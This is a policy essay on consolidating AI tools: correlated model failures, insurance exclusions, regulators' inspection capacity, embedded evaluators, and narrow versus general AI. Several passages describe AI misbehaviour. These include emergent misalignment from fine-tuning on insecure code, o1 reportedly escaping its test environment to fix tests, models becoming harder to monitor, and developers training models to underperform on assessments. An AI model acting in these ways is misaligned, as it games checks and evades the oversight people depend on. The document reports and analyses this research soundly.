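- Chen found that 67 models all failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs. The result rests on only 17 problems.

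Kohli uses the correlation to calculate the equivalent number of independent votes, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where the bracketed factor is the same as in the variance formula. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and twenty tools with a correlation of 0.4 would be equivalent to about 2.3.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that such results depend on what counts as independent. Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, much of the extra correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But the adjustment can also hide real monoculture, because questions that all the models get wrong due to a shared blind spot will look hard.

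This dispute matters less to a company adding up its possible losses than to one deciding whether a different model would help, because two failures on the same day cost the same whether or not the task was hard. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured the effect of using different models for pairs checking the same claims, with classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of classifier, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, that share rose slightly.

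Their formula explains why. For two models with the same error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is high, much of the overlap comes from p², which diversity does not change. For tools that fail only 5 percent of the time, the same drop in correlation would cut joint failures from about 2.0 to 1.5 percent, provided the second model is just as accurate. Diversity therefore prevents a larger share of joint failures when tools are reliable, but the benefit is still modest.

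### Twenty products can be one risk

Most of these studies gave different models the same questions. The retail company would give one model different jobs, and nobody seems to have measured how a current model's failures correlate across jobs. A model that misreads a CV won't necessarily misjudge a borrower. But an outage, a stolen password or a bad update to the model could affect every job at once, even if the company sells the tools separately.

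The nearest recent evidence on separate products comes from software. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. They then let groups of programs vote on each answer, an old way to guard against bugs. Five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, or 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all the programs in a group, the share was below 30 percent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) traced failures in programs from 23 models to a few recurring families of bugs. (Human programmers share mistakes too, as an experiment by Knight and Leveson showed decades ago.)

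The number of products on sale therefore understates how much a company or a market could lose at once. If the failures of twenty separate products on one model had a correlation of 0.4, moving from twenty independent models to the shared one would raise the standard deviation of total losses from 0.97L to 2.86L. Merging the products would then raise it to at most 4.36L. More than half of the increase would come from sharing a model, which companies often do to save on development, and a regulator that worried only about merged products would miss that part of the risk.

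### When a provider goes down

On 25 November 2026, a single incident at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the cloud version of its coding tool Codex. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) lists its length as 4 hours and 24 minutes. OpenAI reported higher error rates, not a complete shutdown. A customer that used all three products still depended on one provider.

Using several providers may not be enough either. dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers identified no common cause. The overlap could have been a coincidence or a sign that all three rely on the same outside service.

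Outages are the most visible shared failure but probably not the most harmful. When a CV screener stops working, users notice, and most employers can wait an afternoon for it to be fixed. A fault that makes the model reject qualified applicants could go unnoticed for months and affect every product that uses the model for similar judgements.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers depend on their clients' losses being mostly unrelated. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 5 percent chance of losing L in a year, needs 0.05L from each to cover the average loss. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.007L per client, so a small margin is enough. If the correlation between clients' losses is only 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.07L per client, more than the average loss itself. Adding clients hardly helps, because the standard deviation per client never falls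 below L√(ρp(1 − p)), where ρ is the correlation and p is each client's chance of a loss.

Several insurers have moved to limit their cover in response. *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, and links the move to fears of correlated losses. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to several specialist kinds of liability cover. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Chubb took a narrower approach, covering some AI risks but excluding "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure hits many clients at once.

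On the law firm Slaughter and May's blog, Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe an industry report's forecast that insurers will start modelling a single flaw in a widely used AI platform and tighten aggregation clauses, which set how a policy treats many claims with one cause. Switching providers may not reassure an insurer. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) reports that Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that correlated losses can spread between clients with different providers, which fits the evidence on shared errors.

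The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh said broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some insurers see a market for the cover these exclusions remove. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions dedicated AI policies from Munich Re and from the start-up Armilla, which works with Lloyd's.

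An exclusion like Chubb's would penalise depending on a popular model more than merging products. If the retail company merged twenty tools that ran on its own small models, a failure would affect only its own customers. If it kept twenty separate products on OpenAI's model, a fault in that model could also affect thousands of other businesses, and the company might not be covered.

### The case for one well-tested system

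Consolidation also concentrates the effort to prevent failures. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement to a shared model benefits everything built on it. If the retail company finds that its shared model misreads foreign diplomas, it can correct the model once. With separate models, it would have to check each tool that reads diplomas, and it might never check one that earns little. A bad update to the shared model can also spread to every function, so the company would still need to release changes gradually.

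Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm determines the outcome. With many algorithms, who gets a job depends on how their rankings interact and on which firm hires first. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think, though they accept that several equally good algorithms together provide more information than one.

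One system could also get a much larger testing budget than any of the tools it replaces. Suppose the failure rate were inversely proportional to spending on testing. Twenty times the budget would then cut it from 5 to 0.25 percent. The merged assistant's expected loss would fall to a twentieth of its original value, and its standard deviation would be about L, almost the same as for twenty independent tools. In practice the gain would be smaller, because much of the testing has to be done separately for each use and each further round tends to find fewer faults. Still, if the company had been neglecting most of its twenty tools, even a modest improvement could outweigh the harm from shared failures.

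The company could also keep some of the independence by putting one interface over its existing narrow models. A fault in the credit model would then leave the CV model working. An interface failure would still stop everything, but engineers can usually repair or bypass an interface faster than they can retrain a general-purpose model.

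## Whether fewer, broader systems are easier to oversee

When companies merge their AI systems, inspectors have fewer systems to check, but each one does more. Oversight could get easier because inspectors can examine each system more closely. It could also get harder because a very broad system has no finite list of uses to test, and passing a test for one use is weak evidence of how the system will perform in another.

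### Two days per tool

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a national authority supervises 1,000 narrow tools with ten inspectors who each work 200 days a year. It then has two inspector-days a year for each tool. If reading the file and learning how the software works takes half a day, a day and a half is left to check the tool's single use.

If companies merge these tools into 100 assistants with ten functions each, the authority has twenty days per assistant, but its inspectors still have 1,000 uses to check. If learning how an assistant works takes them half a day, they have 1.95 days left for each use, 30 percent more than before. If it takes five days, they have the same amount of time for each use as before.

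Even in the better case, the inspectors may want to know whether the functions interfere with each other. Each assistant has 45 pairs of functions, or 4,500 pairs in total across all the assistants. The 450 days saved would allow about 48 minutes per pair.

The inspectors would also deal with as many providers as before, unless the market became more concentrated too.

### Tests with known answers

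This arithmetic assumes that inspectors can test each use separately, which they usually can for a narrow tool. As Wang and colleagues explain, developers hold back some of their examples with known answers. An evaluator runs the tool on these and counts the mistakes. The evaluator knows what to measure and can cover the range of inputs the tool is meant for, and anyone who repeats the test should get the same result.

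An evaluator could test a CV screener for supermarket jobs on 2,000 CVs that were not used to develop it and that experienced recruiters have marked as suitable or unsuitable. If the tool gets 5 percent of them wrong, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or about half a percentage point. The true error rate on similar CVs is therefore probably between 4 and 6 percent. The evaluator can also check whether the tool rejects suitable women more often than suitable men.

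A good score can still be misleading. If the recruiters undervalued older applicants, a screener that copies their judgement will do well on the test. The score is also weak evidence of how well the screener would judge CVs for a different job, such as pharmacist. But the inspector knows which claim the test supports and can order a repeat next year.

General-purpose models have no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between those abilities and real tasks "often quite tenuous". Performance also depends on instructions and fine-tuning that a customer may add after the evaluation. Wang and colleagues cite SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, as an example of this problem. In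 their view, a developer can't judge that well without knowing how people will use the model.

### Two test plans for the same job

A recruiter could use either a dedicated CV screener or a general assistant to sort the same applicants. The test plans might look like this:

| | CV screener | General assistant used to screen CVs |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | One model in fixed software | The model with each employer's instructions and connected tools |
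| Inputs | CVs for listed kinds of job | Anything a recruiter types or uploads |
| Right answers | Recruiters' marks on 2,000 CVs | The same marks for sorting, but none for most other questions |
| Main measure | Error rate, overall and by group | Error rate for each set of instructions, plus graders' opinions of open-ended answers |
| When to retest | After the provider retrains or changes the tool | After a model update, new instructions or a new connected tool |
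| What a pass supports | Use on similar CVs | Use on similar CVs with the tested instructions |

If fifty employers write their own instructions and the supplier updates the model four times a year, testing every combination takes 200 runs a year, or 400,000 CV readings. At the mid-2026 price used earlier, 0.04 cents a reading, the computing would cost $160 a year. Repeating the sorting test is therefore affordable, although someone still has to study the failures.

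It is harder to test a system on the other questions a recruiter might ask, such as whether an applicant would fit in with a young team. Nobody has a set of right answers to that question, and an evaluator can't list every similar question in advance.

This difficulty comes mostly from how open the product is, much less from the general-purpose model inside it. There is no limit to the number of tests an open assistant might need. But if the retail software company fixes the instructions, accepts only CVs and returns only a score, an inspector can test the product like any other CV screener, as long as the company retests it whenever the model changes. A merged product with twenty such functions needs about twenty such tests, plus any checks for interference. Aidoc's device for eleven findings, for example, was evaluated one finding at a time.

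Inspectors may also take longer to work out who caused a failure. Wang and colleagues note that the developer of a narrow tool often works closely with the customer, so both know what it is for. If a general assistant rejects qualified job applicants, the cause could be the model's developer, the company that adapted the model or the employer's instructions. Once a company has fine-tuned a model and built it into a product, nobody can cleanly separate these contributions.

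### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so evaluators can study each in much more depth. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window was one month for all four companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

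Evaluators have since started working inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late to catch dangerous behaviour during development or internal use. It adds that the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it runs the model. Apollo Research does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about procedures is hard to dispute, because questioning a model can't reveal which of its developer's computers lack a monitor.

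In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions.

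METR's November report shows what this access can achieve. To estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's best estimate was about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can therefore read METR's main conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

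In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot starting in early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

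- OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.
- Transluce can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about internal-only models.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.
- Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

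Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

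Inspection this deep is feasible only because there are so few developers. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and mostly addressed one question. Doing the same at 1,000 software vendors would take around 600 people working for a year. If many products are built on a few models, evaluators can study a few companies to learn about something that affects all of those products.

But these evaluators study deception, sabotage and the speed of AI research. A national authority can't learn from their findings whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly, so somebody still has to run the CV test. Their work is also harder to repeat than that test, because a second team would need the same access and the redacted evidence. In the EU, the AI Office can order access to the systems it supervises, so it would depend less on a company's consent.

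### Frontier models are getting harder to monitor

Some problems appear only after a company deploys a system, so overseers also need to monitor it in use. The UK AI Security Institute has been tracking how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in frontier models, some faster than the institute had expected.

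The case for consolidation is weaker if companies replace simple tools with frontier agents. A CV screener that only returns a score gives a monitor little to watch. An agent that reads CVs, writes to applicants and updates the payroll takes many more actions, and a monitor could miss a harmful one. Companies would avoid this problem if they put twenty simple models behind one interface or used a frontier model only to produce scores.

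### Many small systems and few inspectors

National authorities will have legal powers over high-risk systems, but the EU postponed the duties for these systems partly because the authorities and the technical standards were not ready. Without an agreed test for CV screeners, two inspectors could judge the same file differently.

Standards would help most where many products do the same job. Once experts agree on how to test CV screeners, every authority can use the method on all of them, so the work of writing it is spread over hundreds of inspections. The same method would work for the CV function of a merged assistant if that function is closed. It would help much less with an open assistant, because experts would have to keep extending it to new uses.

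Merging functions from different fields can also make inspections harder to staff. An inspector who understands hiring may know little about lending, so inspecting an assistant that does both would take two specialists and possibly two authorities. If they disagreed about a shared component, the company could not satisfy both.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect US legislators and regulators to remain short of time, attention and technical skill. They conclude that the government should concentrate its effort on the largest developers.

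### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating frontier developers as companies, based on their spending. Their sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from publishing information to the close supervision that nuclear plants receive. They take no position on which duties are best.

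A model's properties are a poor guide to its risk. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. Some dangers also come from how a company behaves, and a rule about models would not cover them. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

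Regulating companies would also avoid arguments over what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, whether it had trained a new model or changed an old one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of rules that target uses of AI. They point to HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs and services. In their reading, an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it influences who sees the advert. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, want most rules to target uses and their effects. Much of the disagreement comes from the different risks they have in mind. For example, an employer can't detect that a frontier model has learned to deceive its developer. Testing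 at the developer's office, however, is a poor way to find out whether the employer's software rejects qualified applicants.

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they do not consider how to regulate narrow tools, such as systems for processing insurance claims or recognising faces. They also admit to having no "very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier. Their paper is therefore not a plan for replacing the EU's duties on hiring and credit tools.

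### What happens to the incentive to merge

Adding a company-level duty would not change the merging condition set out earlier, because that condition does not include firm-level costs. The incentive to merge would disappear only if the legislature also abolished the cost of each file. The retail company would almost certainly never spend $1 billion on general AI research, so the proposal would not affect it.

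The proposal could encourage narrow models at companies near the $1 billion threshold. The sample wording counts only research spending on models meant for a wide range of tasks, so a company that spends $900 million on general models and $300 million on narrow ones would fall below the threshold. If it moved the $300 million into general models, it would be covered. It could avoid this by keeping its narrow models or by licensing a general model from a larger developer. Keeping the narrow models would slow consolidation, but licensing would put more products on the same few models.

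Among developers well above the threshold, the duty would cost the biggest ones the least relative to their spending. If it cost $20 million a year, that would be 2 percent of spending for a company that spends $1 billion and 0.1 percent for one that spends $20 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a high threshold to reduce the pressure towards market concentration. That seems right for start-ups, which would pay nothing, but less certain for a mid-sized developer about to cross the threshold.

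A legislature could go further than that proposal and supervise ordinary software vendors as companies too. If a vendor's tools had twenty uses, an authority could check the vendor's general procedures and thoroughly test three of those uses, chosen at random each year, instead of requiring a file for each tool. If the authority counted uses rather than tools, merging tools would not reduce the vendor's compliance costs.

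The savings would come partly from checking less. If five of the twenty uses had serious faults, the authority would have a 60 percent chance each year of finding at least one. If only one use did, the chance would be 15 percent. The FDA had a similar concern about unchecked products when it denied Harrison.ai's petition on imaging software.

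## What per-system costs mean for the safety case for narrow AI

Some AI safety researchers would rather have many narrow tools than a few general agents. If they are right, a law that imposes compliance costs for each tool could discourage the safer design. Whether it does depends on what the law requires of general systems. It also depends on what "narrow" means, because a single-purpose tool can run on a model with many other abilities.

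### Why narrow AI might be safer

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues against picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals. He starts from how engineers produce AI systems and the tasks those systems perform. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of services could automate nearly every task, including AI research. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service stops once it has translated the document.

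A system that can only translate can't plan a cyberattack, even if its training goes badly wrong. Its engineers can write down what a good translation is and test for it. If research, planning and purchasing are separate services, people can decide what passes from one to the next, so no single system has to control the whole project.

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He is least worried about systems with only one of these, such as an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, or the Go program AlphaGo, which was highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. He opposes building systems with all three, at least for now. He also thinks engineers could probably train a narrow system to beat people at nearly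 any discrete, well-defined task, so giving up general agents might sacrifice less than it seems.

Aguirre's proposed rules follow the same scheme. A system weak in all three properties would face no special requirements, and one strong in a single property would face duties that depend on its use. A system strong in two would need a safety case (a documented argument that its risks are acceptably low) and an independent audit, and one strong in all three would need approval before training. So even Aguirre would not exempt every narrow tool, and he compares a controllable tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but less so than a pet tiger.

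This case for narrow AI is mostly about catastrophes, while the EU's list of high-risk uses mostly concerns harms such as unfair hiring and lending. A system with a single narrow ability can cause such harms, as when a CV screener rejects older applicants.

### The pressure towards agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that tool AIs can stay competitive. These systems only supply information, such as classifications or predictions, while people approve and carry out every action. Waiting for approval is slow, so a company whose AI acts by itself will tend to win business from one whose AI only advises. Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent because they can learn how to learn, for instance by choosing which data to collect next.

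This argument is about agency more than breadth, since Aguirre's auction bot is a narrow agent. It favours general agents only where the valuable job is broad, such as running a supermarket chain's recruitment from advert to contract.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument. It says that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and that developers want this because their users do. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

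Drexler answers that a general agent offers no compelling value over a collection of services, which can perform the same functions and give people more places to check and intervene. He doesn't rule out dangerous agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post replies that anyone who can build aligned general AI could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent, whether or not tools were among the components. It regards this as a danger of alignment research in general, which seems right.

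So far, Gwern's forecast has been the better description of what companies want to sell. Drexler wrote just before companies began building many services on one general model, which blurs the boundaries between the services he described. But his point about checking still stands, because a company can put a person between two services even if both run on the same model.

A compliance file costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so it hardly affects what frontier developers build. If per-system duties affect the choice between narrow and general AI, they probably do so through the companies that build or buy ordinary business tools.

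### Whether the law taxes the narrow option

Suppose the retail software company has four high-risk uses. On the earlier reading of the European Commission's supporting study, a tool costs about €10,000 for work that recurs with each system and €19,000 for work that recurs with each use. Testing a pair of functions together costs an invented €1,000. The charge for staying narrow then depends on how the law treats a general product that does all four jobs:

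| What the general product owes | Four narrow tools | One general product | Extra cost of staying narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same evidence for each use | €116,000 | €92,000 | €24,000 |
| Nothing, because its maker names no high-risk use | €116,000 | €0 | €116,000 |
| The same evidence, plus €100,000 for being general | €116,000 | €192,000 | −€76,000 |

In the first row, the law makes separate tools more expensive, but the company can avoid the extra cost by putting its four narrow models behind one interface, which gives up little of what Drexler values.

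The second row is more worrying because the extra cost is almost five times as large, and the open-ended product, which nobody can fully test, avoids it. US medical rules are close to the second row, since a chatbot needs no clearance if its maker makes no medical claims. The EU would be nearer the first row if the Commission keeps its draft guidelines, which treat high-risk uses as part of a general product's purpose unless the maker clearly excludes them.

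The case in the third row looks unlikely in the EU, where makers of general-purpose models can spread the cost of complying with model-level rules over many products.

A narrow tool may also disappear because its sales can't cover the cost of its compliance file. A supermarket manager who can no longer buy a cheap CV screener might paste the CVs into a general assistant instead. Even if this gave the supermarket chain a provider's duties, an authority would probably never find out. This kind of substitution seems the most direct way for per-system costs to move work from narrow tools to general ones, and nobody appears to have measured it.

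### Product, model and permissions

The retail company could make its CV screener narrow by restricting the product, the model or the permissions:

| | Narrow product | Narrow model | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company restricts | The tasks that the interface and instructions allow | What the network is able to do | What the system can read, change or spend |
| Example | A general model behind a screen that accepts only CVs | A small network that can only score CVs | A screener that returns a score and can't email anyone |
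| How the restriction could fail | An applicant hides instructions in a CV | Someone retrains the network | An engineer connects the screener to the payroll |

A single-purpose product built on a general model keeps most of that model's abilities. Ordinary users cannot use them, but an attacker or a customer with access to the settings may be able to. So the first argument for narrow AI, that limited abilities limit harm, applies far more to narrow models than to narrow products. The argument about testing applies to both, provided the product's interface keeps the model's other abilities out of reach.

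A system's permissions can matter more than its size or generality. A small credit model that freezes customers' accounts without human approval could do more damage in an hour than a frontier model that only sends a manager a score.

Per-system duties apply to each product, and the company could merge four products without changing any model or permission. A fall in the number of files is therefore poor evidence that narrow AI, in the sense that matters for catastrophes, is declining.

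### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a general model for one job can also change how it behaves on other tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. When they asked it eight selected questions about other subjects, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. On a set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

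The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. Training on secure code didn't produce it either. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

Later work found the effect in other models and with other data. The same team reported misaligned answers in up to 50 percent of cases when it published the work in *Nature* in 2026. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters. However, OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025)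 that only a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour.

Most business data are presumably closer to the secure code than to the insecure code, so a company that fine-tunes a model on properly marked CVs may see no such effect. The medical result is more worrying, because a careless company could collect bad advice by accident. A test of only the intended task might miss the change. If the product can only return a score, a misaligned model has few ways to misbehave, though it could still score people badly.

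The experiments also show a weakness in judging modifications by the computing power they use. Training on 6,000 examples changed GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects, but fine-tuning on that scale uses far less computing power than the threshold at which the EU treats a customer as the provider of a modified model. China's regulator would be more likely to learn of such a modification, because changing a model's weights there will probably require a full filing.

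### Models that never learned the dangerous part

A developer can also limit a model's abilities by removing material from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing required, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models resisted learning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text.

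This limit is much harder to remove than an instruction in a product's settings. But the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt. A search tool could therefore restore some of what the filter removed, so such a model also needs narrow permissions.

A filtered model is still general. It can sort CVs, plan shifts and write poems, and lacks only the knowledge its developer removed. For a company that needs a cheap base for twenty tools, one filtered model may be more practical than twenty narrow ones, and it provides some of the protection that advocates of narrow AI want. But filtering doesn't prevent a flaw in the shared model from affecting all twenty tools, and removing biology knowledge won't stop the model from ranking job applicants unfairly.

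### Safe harbours for narrow systems

A legislature that wanted to favour narrow AI could create a safe harbour, which spares a company some duty or liability if its product meets set conditions. The EU's exemption for minor tasks is a limited version of this, but it doesn't cover tools that rank or score people.

Exempting every narrow tool from every requirement would be a mistake, because narrow tools cause most of the harm that the high-risk list is meant to prevent. A better exemption would waive the work repeated for each system but keep the tests for each use. In the example above, the four separate tools would cost €76,000, €16,000 less than the general product in the first row. The company would still have to show that its screener treats applicants fairly. However, the exemption would remove some useful protection, since the waived work includes a security test.

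The obvious way to game a safe harbour is to give a general model a filter that refuses off-topic requests. A US Senate bill on chatbots, for example, excludes services that give only "contextualized replies" and can't respond on topics outside a narrow specified purpose. A company could qualify by adding such a filter, then let customers switch it off later.

Inspectors could counter this by removing the filter and giving the model unrelated tasks. If the model can do them, the company could qualify only by showing that its permissions are narrow and that the customer can't change them. That would exclude many harmless products built on licensed models, so the legislature would have to decide whether to judge the product or the model.

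### Duties that rise with generality

Aguirre's scheme instead charges more for general systems. For a product with a fixed list of functions, the charge is easy to set. Merging the four tools in the first row saves €24,000, so a charge of €8,000 for each function after the first would cancel the incentive to merge. This charge is close to the cost of the per-system work, so it would be simpler to require that work for each use.

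An open assistant has no list of functions to count, so the authority would have to measure generality some other way, perhaps by testing the system in many fields and counting those in which it does about as well as a person. A developer could then train the model to fail tests outside its chosen field and restore those abilities after the assessment.

The developer could also divide a general agent into many narrow-looking services that call one another. This is hard to police because it resembles the arrangement Drexler recommends. The two differ in whether people make the decisions between services, which a diagram of the software may not show. The Commission's draft rule on connected systems would count both arrangements as one system if their joint output materially influenced a decision about someone. That would stop the evasion, but a carefully supervised set of services would also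 get no credit for being separate.

### Approving a component once

A regulator could instead approve a shared model once and let every product cite the approval. China's registration route and the US rules for cloud services already give companies some credit of this kind. If the approval covered a third of the per-system work, merging the four tools would save €14,000 instead of €24,000. Small vendors would also benefit, because keeping a single narrow tool on the market would cost them less.

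The approach favours narrow products but not narrow models. It would encourage more companies to build on the same few approved models, which would make simultaneous failures more likely. A regulator could limit this by approving several models, or by making approval of small specialised ones quick and cheap.

A supplier could game the approval process by submitting a cautious version of its model and updating it afterward. A vendor could cite the approval for a job nobody had tested, or keep citing it after fine-tuning the model. Tying the approval to one exact set of weights would address the updates and the fine-tuning, but companies would then be slower to install security fixes. For filtered models, the approval would also have to list the outside tools a product may connect to, because a search engine could undo part of the filtering.

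### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Their summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly by breadth. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, even if it is otherwise narrow. The summary has no separate category for narrow AI.

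The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that "advanced" means trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that companies building or selling such systems would later need a charter. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI. The retail company's small models would be far below the threshold. If it rebuilt its tools on a frontier model, it would depend on a supplier with a charter and might need one itself. For ordinary business software, the pause would therefore favour narrow models much more strongly than the EU's file costs favour merging.

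The threshold measures computing power, though, not generality. It would cover a huge model that only predicts the weather and miss a small model that can do many different tasks. Developers could stay below it by training more efficiently, by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by connecting several models that each used less than 10²⁵ operations.

A separate ban covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Any one of six listed traits would be enough, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. This test doesn't depend on breadth either, so the ban could cover a specialised biology model. The article argues that the bill would outlaw frontier labs' current AI, since the bill's sponsors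 say current models can already automate AI research and hack into computers. That seems a fair reading of the wording it quotes. Companies would then have to move any product built on those models to something more limited.

Because the ban applies to systems that display a trait, a developer might avoid tests that could reveal one. Penalties of up to 20 years in prison would strengthen that temptation. But they also apply to reckless violations, according to Reason, and a court might well consider it reckless to avoid an obvious test.

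Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI. That bill would cover the systems Drexler and Aguirre worry about most, but it wouldn't change the retail company's reasons for merging its four tools or keeping them apart.
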